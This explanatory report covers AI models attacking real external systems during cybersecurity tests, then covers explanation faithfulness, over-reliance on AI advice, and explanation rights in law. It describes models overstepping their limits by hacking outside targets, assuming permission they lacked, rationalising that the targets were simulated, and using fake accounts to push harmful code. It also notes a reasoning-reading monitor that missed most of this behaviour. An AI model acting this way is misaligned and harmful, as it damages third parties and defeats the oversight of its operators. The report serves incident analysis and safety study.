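Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). The prompts had described a simulation without internet access, so the models, "arguably reasonably", treated real systems as part of the exercise.

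The evidence for this was mainly what the models had written. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the program would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic did say that the model's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour. The company was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

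Critics immediately objected that Anthropic had taken the models' stated beliefs at face value. One suspected motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts whatever belief allows it to finish the task. In that case, a trained tendency to finish the task caused both the belief and the attack. The critic asked whether Anthropic had read the activations, or had inserted doubts into the models' reasoning to see whether the attacks stopped. Another commenter thought that looking for the model's "true" belief could mislead. If a model has talked itself into believing it is in a simulation, an accurate reading of its activations will show that belief, and the behaviour is no less worrying. Others sided with Anthropic, pointing out that the models had not set out to attack anyone real.

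### Signs of biased reasoning

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) largely accepted the objection. It still identified the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but added two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. The other was recklessness, or a willingness to continue the task even when this could do harm.

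It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to attack outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less closely than the others.

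To look for bias, the researchers showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 transcript separately to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the outputs as evidence of a real system about 1 per cent of the time, described them as simulated 72 per cent of the time, and otherwise did not address the question. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66 per cent against 31, over the period when it was actively testing whether the internet was real.

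These gaps overstate the bias, because the copies had to answer the question and had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. Someone who trusted that prompt could reasonably dismiss the first few signs of a real system. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the odds still favour a simulation by 33 to 1. After five independent signs, the odds are 99 to 243, which makes the real internet about 71 per cent likely. A fair reader can therefore start out sure it is a simulation, but should become less sure as the signs accumulate.

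Mythos 5 became more sure as it worked that it was not affecting real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the program, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero.

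The answers also depended on factors irrelevant to whether the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgement in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent.

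### Did the belief cause the attack?

If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting the belief should have stopped them. The researchers tested this by editing the transcripts at key points and letting the models continue from there.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target is real | Says it may be real: 11% → 88%. Goes ahead: about 45% either way |
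| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host is on the public internet | Original plan: 0%. Looks for a simulated alternative: 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Acts on the real target: 69% → 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access is not permitted | Acts on the real target: 69% → 23% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Backs off: 5.5% → 0% |
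| Research model | Inserted "this is real" into its reasoning | Backs off: 5.5% → 100% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation of Mythos 5, because the added signs changed what the model wrote but not what it did. However, they may have changed its wording more than its belief. When the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, similar signs raised the share of answers saying they might from 10 to only 17 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The second row shows that the model did respond once the evidence was unambiguous.

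Opus 4.7 already recognised the company as real, so further proof made no difference. Its fault was instead that it assumed it had permission. In re-runs, its reasoning questioned this only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, now looked like luck. When the researchers re-ran the transcript from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. But when its instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. That result supports part of the July explanation, since the lack of that option was a fault in the exercise.

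Another experiment suggests why the models were so hard to stop. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of re-runs when it came immediately before the next step, but in 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The full run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so one warning at the beginning might have had little effect by the end.

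### What the activations added

The researchers also used NLAs to translate the models' activations into text. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the NLA's explanations indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, the T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word. It detected words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of the positions in sentences that described a simulation and at 8.2 per cent in similar text.

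Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive by itself. An NLA might mention a real web page because the model was processing one, whatever the model had concluded about it. In 4 per cent of the answers where Mythos 5 denied doing harm, the NLA consistently described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

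The case for biased reasoning therefore rests mostly on behaviour. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, so the case does not show that it lied about the simulation. Anthropic criticised its own July account, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

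### Isolation, monitoring and training

If the models were only misled, better isolation and accurate prompts should prevent similar incidents. If they also explain away evidence of harm, similar incidents could happen wherever isolation fails, and developers have to change the training too.

Anthropic had started on both by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to confirm that the internet is off before each evaluation and that the exercise can be solved. They also have to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because a claim becomes false if the isolation fails and can then mislead the model.

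Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and tightened its checks for tasks that reward cheating. To find out how such tasks affect a model, its researchers trained one on 80 of them. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, that model attacked an imitation of Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

The September investigation looked for the origin of the bias and found no single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Anthropic also found that it had trained the released version of Mythos 5 without certain tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it only for accepting that a task is impossible. It had trained another version with those tasks, but staff had found the released one more usable.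 Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake.

The researchers tested this by taking a version of the model from the middle of training and training it further on a broader set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse. The experiment shows that the extra tasks reduce the bias, but it doesn't show what caused the bias.

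The diagnosis also matters for monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning referred to a simulation and the monitor concluded that no harm was occurring. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But removing the reasoning would not work in every case, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

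### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July and disclosed it on 4 August in its *Incident Report*. A hidden misconfiguration could not explain this incident, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), there were 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

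AISI was at first unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the question for AISI by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. Mistakenly believing that it was in a simulation cannot easily explain the second result. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation.

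Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, 23 October. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises its verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

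That dispute is hard to settle with more simulations. In Anthropic's recreation of a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it concludes that an exercise is a harmless game, or better if it concludes that its conduct is being tested.

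### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incidents, so anyone can see what evidence the model had and how the model interpreted it. In July, Anthropic said it could not yet release the other transcripts, which could identify the organisations that the models attacked. Most of the percentages also depend on AI graders, and the researchers could not check every verdict by hand. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

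METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The September account appeared before that review, so its findings are Anthropic's own. AISI's experiments independently support the finding that Mythos 5 justifies its actions with bad arguments, but they concern a different incident and do not test Anthropic's readings of the model's activations or its account of what went wrong in training.

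## What explanations do for users and for people affected

METR has weeks to check Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity incidents. A doctor who sees a model's diagnosis may have a minute to decide whether to follow its advice. A refused loan applicant wants to know whether the decision was justified and whether she can get it changed, but she may have only a letter to judge from.

### Trust and warranted trust

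Developers often say they build explanations to increase trust, which is a good aim only if the model deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI model as the belief that it will do some particular thing, together with a willingness to bear the risk that it won't. The paper calls that thing a contract, which might be to give correct answers or to treat applicants of different races alike. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, so a lender may have good reason to trust a model to rank applicants by risk but not to be fair.

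Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. As in Woodward's theory of causes, this can be tested with an intervention, in which someone makes the model better or worse and sees whether people's trust changes. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A company with a large budget tends to build both a better model and a better-looking interface. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model is good, because they would trust it just as much if an engineer secretly degraded its predictions.

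People can gain warranted trust in a model from its record, if past cases resemble future ones. They can also gain it by understanding how the model actually reasons and judging that reasoning sound. An explanation can support this second kind of trust only if it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Suppose a loan officer trusts a loan model because its letters give sensible reasons about debt. If the letters stay the same, she will keep trusting the model however much weight it gives to the applicant's district.

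On this account, a good explanation sometimes lowers trust. It can also make a poor model useful. For example, an explanation might show that a credit model that is right half the time is usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about the self-employed. The loan officer could then follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the self-employed.

Jacovi and colleagues also object to experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task. When participants have nothing to lose, their answers do not measure trust. An experiment is more informative if it gives participants a stake in the outcome and records whether they follow the model's advice.

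### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

People can make more accurate decisions with an AI without relying on it more appropriately. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its users cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and follow 60 per cent of each. They get 56 questions right, 48 by following right answers and 8 by rejecting wrong ones. The developer then adds explanations, and users follow 90 per cent of each, still unable to tell them apart. They now get 74 questions right (72 + 2), but they accept 18 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, up from 12.

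This problem affected much of the early research. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) lists studies in which explanations made people more accurate but the AI alone was more accurate still. In one, people trying to recognise deceptive reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time by themselves and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

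### Explanations that made people agree

For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Participants earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90 per cent of the reviews right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

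About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words that LIME highlighted or a phrase that one of the researchers picked out. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument for the AI's answer.

On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88 per cent, and none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

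These averages combine two opposite effects. Showing people an explanation as well as the AI's confidence helped them when the AI was right, but made them do worse on beer reviews and LSAT questions when it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Highlighting may do this by directing attention. Someone who sees the praise at the start of a review highlighted may stop reading before the reviewer expresses disappointment. Some participants said they used the highlights to read faster.

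Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and the researchers suggest that participants relied on the AI less after noticing them.

Another version gave arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as they should, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

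Studies of doctors have also found little benefit from explanations, although doctors have more expertise and more at stake than crowdworkers reading beer reviews. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI and 87.7 per cent with its predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) reported in JAMA that a biased model misled clinicians even when they saw heat maps with its predictions.

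### When explanations make checking cheaper

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a weighing of costs and benefits. If checking always reveals the right answer, a simple version of the idea is that a person should check when

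(1 − a) × v > c,

where a is the AI's accuracy, v is what replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth to the person, and c is the cost of checking. With an accuracy of 0.8 and a value of 10, checking gains 2 on average. If it costs 5 without an explanation and 1 with one, the explanation makes checking worthwhile. But if it costs only 1 to begin with, people will check anyway, and the explanation will make no difference.

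The experiment used mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The experiment measured over-reliance as the percentage of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

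The highlighted path made no difference on small (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) mazes. On 50 × 50 mazes, where finding the exit without help takes much longer, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy rose. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted an effect on the medium mazes, so the cost-benefit argument did not fully match the results. It may still explain why Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit, because a person checking a highlighted phrase in a review still has to read the rest of the review.

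The maze experiment used no real model, so the path could not be faithful to a model's reasoning. It still helped, because anyone could compare it with the walls. A worked solution to a maths problem can help in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was wrong about its method, but a reader could follow the steps and confirm that the answer was 95. A heat map on an X-ray offers no such check, because the doctor still has to make the diagnosis. The letter that gives the loan applicant's address as the reason for refusing her doesn't let her check the decision either. She can confirm where she lives, but not whether people in her district are more likely to default.

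### Deceptive explanations

Every wrong suggestion in the maze experiment came with a visible fault, but a language model can support a wrong answer with an argument that seems sound. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examines how such arguments affect people.

Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise it. About half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw an explanation. Half of the explanations were deceptive. The researchers produced them by having GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". These explanations were therefore rationalisations by design, generated to support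 verdicts the researchers had chosen.

Wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking or having little trust in AI did not reliably protect people. However, participants found an explanation less credible when it did not logically support the verdict. For example, one explanation argued that the broadcaster Newsmax was planning to expand because it supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, but both claims could be true of a company with no such plans.

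Danry and colleagues kept only the best explanations, so their results indicate what a careful deceiver could achieve, not how often ordinary mistakes mislead people. At least one of their examples is also mislabelled. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classify as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used this item as labelled, anyone who believed the correct explanation would have counted as deceived. Such errors would make deception look more effective than it is, although this one cannot have affected the results for headlines.

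Newer models can argue at length and answer objections. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) studies conversations in which a model tries to persuade people that conspiracy theories are true. Earlier research had found that conversations with models reduced people's belief in conspiracies. The paper cites evidence that models persuade by presenting a lot of relevant evidence, and considers whether this might work about equally well for false beliefs. The models in these conversations were arguing for a position, not explaining a decision, but a model that has to justify a wrong decision could argue in the same way.

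### Should explanations be convincing?

If a colleague can explain her conclusion well, we usually take this as a sign that the conclusion is right, because a wrong conclusion is harder to defend. The strength of this sign depends on how much more often right answers come with convincing explanations than wrong ones do:

odds after = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong).

Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives convincing explanations for 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation is then 92 per cent likely to be right. The developer then trains the AI to be more convincing, until it gives convincing explanations for 95 per cent of its right answers and 95 per cent of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation is now no evidence that an answer is right. Users who trust these explanations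 as much as before will be 92 per cent sure of the answers, though only 80 per cent of them are right.

This is the main argument against making plausibility a goal. The LSAT experiment came close to testing it, because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong, in a similar tone and length. The quality of an argument was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right, and people who saw the argument for the AI's answer did worse when the AI was wrong.

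People also tend to like explanations that do not improve their decisions. Bansal and colleagues showed participants explanations written by a person, which gave arguments for both answers if the AI was unsure. With these explanations, 70 per cent of participants found the AI useful on beer reviews, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only its confidence. The figures were 65 and 49 per cent for book reviews, and 63 and 45 per cent for the LSAT. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate on any of the tasks.

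An explanation that nobody understands is useless. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes may be faithful to the model and still be no use to a doctor. Jacovi and colleagues hold that a model's reasoning can give people grounds for trust only if they understand it, so developers have to consider what their readers can follow.

A developer can make an explanation clear without making it persuasive. A rejected applicant can easily understand "The same application from another district would have succeeded", but it is more likely to anger her than to satisfy her. Developers can test whether an explanation is clear by asking readers to predict what the model will do with a changed input, and whether it helps users by comparing how often they follow right and wrong advice. An explanation that only makes people agree may do well in a satisfaction survey, but it will do badly on both of these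 tests.

Comparing right and wrong advice requires cases with known answers, which can be hard to get. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Readers' predictions about the model are easier to check, because the lender can run the model right away.

### The right to an explanation in European law

Unlike a user, who can accept or reject an AI's advice, a refused applicant needs an explanation mainly to find out whether she can challenge the decision. European law gives her a right to an explanation.

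The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this decision asked the EU's Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

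According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

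In effect, the ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and readable. The letter blaming the loan applicant's debts fails because it does not describe the procedure the lender applied, and a printout of the model's weights would fail because she could not understand it.

Rerunning the model with changed inputs seems to fit the ruling best of the available methods. The lender could tell the first applicant that it used her debt ratio, late payment and address. It could add that the same application from another district would have succeeded, and that neither a debt ratio of 0.10 nor a clean payment record would have changed the result. A regulator can check each of these statements. A single counterfactual would give her too little information, and Shapley values would not show her what result different entries would have produced. A language model's own account of its reasons would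 need testing before a lender could claim that it described the procedure actually applied.

Companies sometimes refuse to explain a decision because the explanation would reveal trade secrets. In that case, the Court of Justice requires them to give the information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not automatically exclude the applicant's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes the result as a duty to explain the algorithm without disclosing it. One way to do this is to report how changing a few inputs would affect the decision, since this reveals little about the formula.

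### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR ruling concerns automated decisions, but the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with an AI system's help. Under *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

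Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so anyone entitled to an explanation under the GDPR has to rely on the GDPR.

It is unclear when this right begins. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the current start dates. However, an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules for classifying the uses in the annex as high-risk. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, cites late technical standards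 and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to the list in the annex.

Article 86 also creates a problem that no method for explaining models can solve alone. If a loan officer reads a score and then refuses the loan, an explanation of the score does not show what part the score played in her decision. The lender could use a procedure from Danry and colleagues, who had people record a judgement before and after seeing the AI's verdict. If the officer's first judgement was to approve the loan, the applicant learns a great deal about the AI system's role in the refusal.

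The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on what companies have to provide, and warns that without them the right to explanation could become a formality. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court of Justice's reasoning about the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a fixed time if they think they owe no explanation. It also wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to the authorities.

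### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have to send people they refuse an adverse-action notice stating the reason. Federal Financial Analytics' *CFPB Demands Adverse-Action Notices No Matter AI Opacity* (2022) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, made clear in May 2022 that this includes lenders that use "black-box" models, even if nobody understands how the model works.

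Such a notice can leave out what the applicant most needs to know if it is based on a ranking of inputs. The third loan applicant, for example, could get his loan by changing both his address and his debts, but not by changing either alone. With the same stand-in values as before, the Shapley values are 2.5 for his address, 1.55 for his late payments and 0.35 for his debts. A notice based on these values would probably give the address and the late payments as reasons. Both did raise his score, but he might wrongly conclude that his debts hardly matter. Another lender might use a different attribution method and give different reasons for the same refusal.

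The law can change what an applicant can do about a model's reasons, even when those reasons stay the same. In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an article by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. One of them, in force since 21 July, eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending rule could be discriminatory because it disproportionately harmed one group, even without intent to discriminate. An applicant who learns that the loan model penalises a district whose residents are mostly of one race can no longer use that test under Regulation B to challenge the rule.

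### Getting a decision reversed

An explanation can lead to a reversal if it exposes something the lender has to put right, most simply a mistake in the data. If the first applicant does not live in the marked district, the letter about her address reveals the error, and with the correct address her score falls to 0. If she had received the letter about her debts instead, she would have checked the figure of 45 per cent, found it accurate, and had nothing to dispute.

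If the data are correct, the applicant has to challenge the rule itself. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom BEUC quotes, points out that someone with a right against discrimination needs to see what factors went into a decision. The letter about the address gives the applicant evidence for a discrimination complaint, but whether she succeeds depends on the law. If the rule is lawful, she learns from the explanation only that she would have to move house before applying again.

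BEUC argues that explanations help people challenge unfair decisions and discourage companies from using unfair criteria, but it gives no figures on how many people have used explanations to overturn a decision. CK's case is not encouraging, because she needed several proceedings in Austria and a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice to establish what a company had to tell her about a refusal over €10 a month. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the credit assessment was right, and it left the dispute over the information to the Austrian court.

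BEUC also wants people to be able to ask for a human to intervene. The reviewer would then be much like the participants in the experiments, reading a model's decision and a list of reasons for it. If the lender supplies the letter about debts, the reviewer may well find it persuasive and confirm the refusal. The applicant has a better chance if the reviewer first decides from the application alone, then changes the address and runs the model again.
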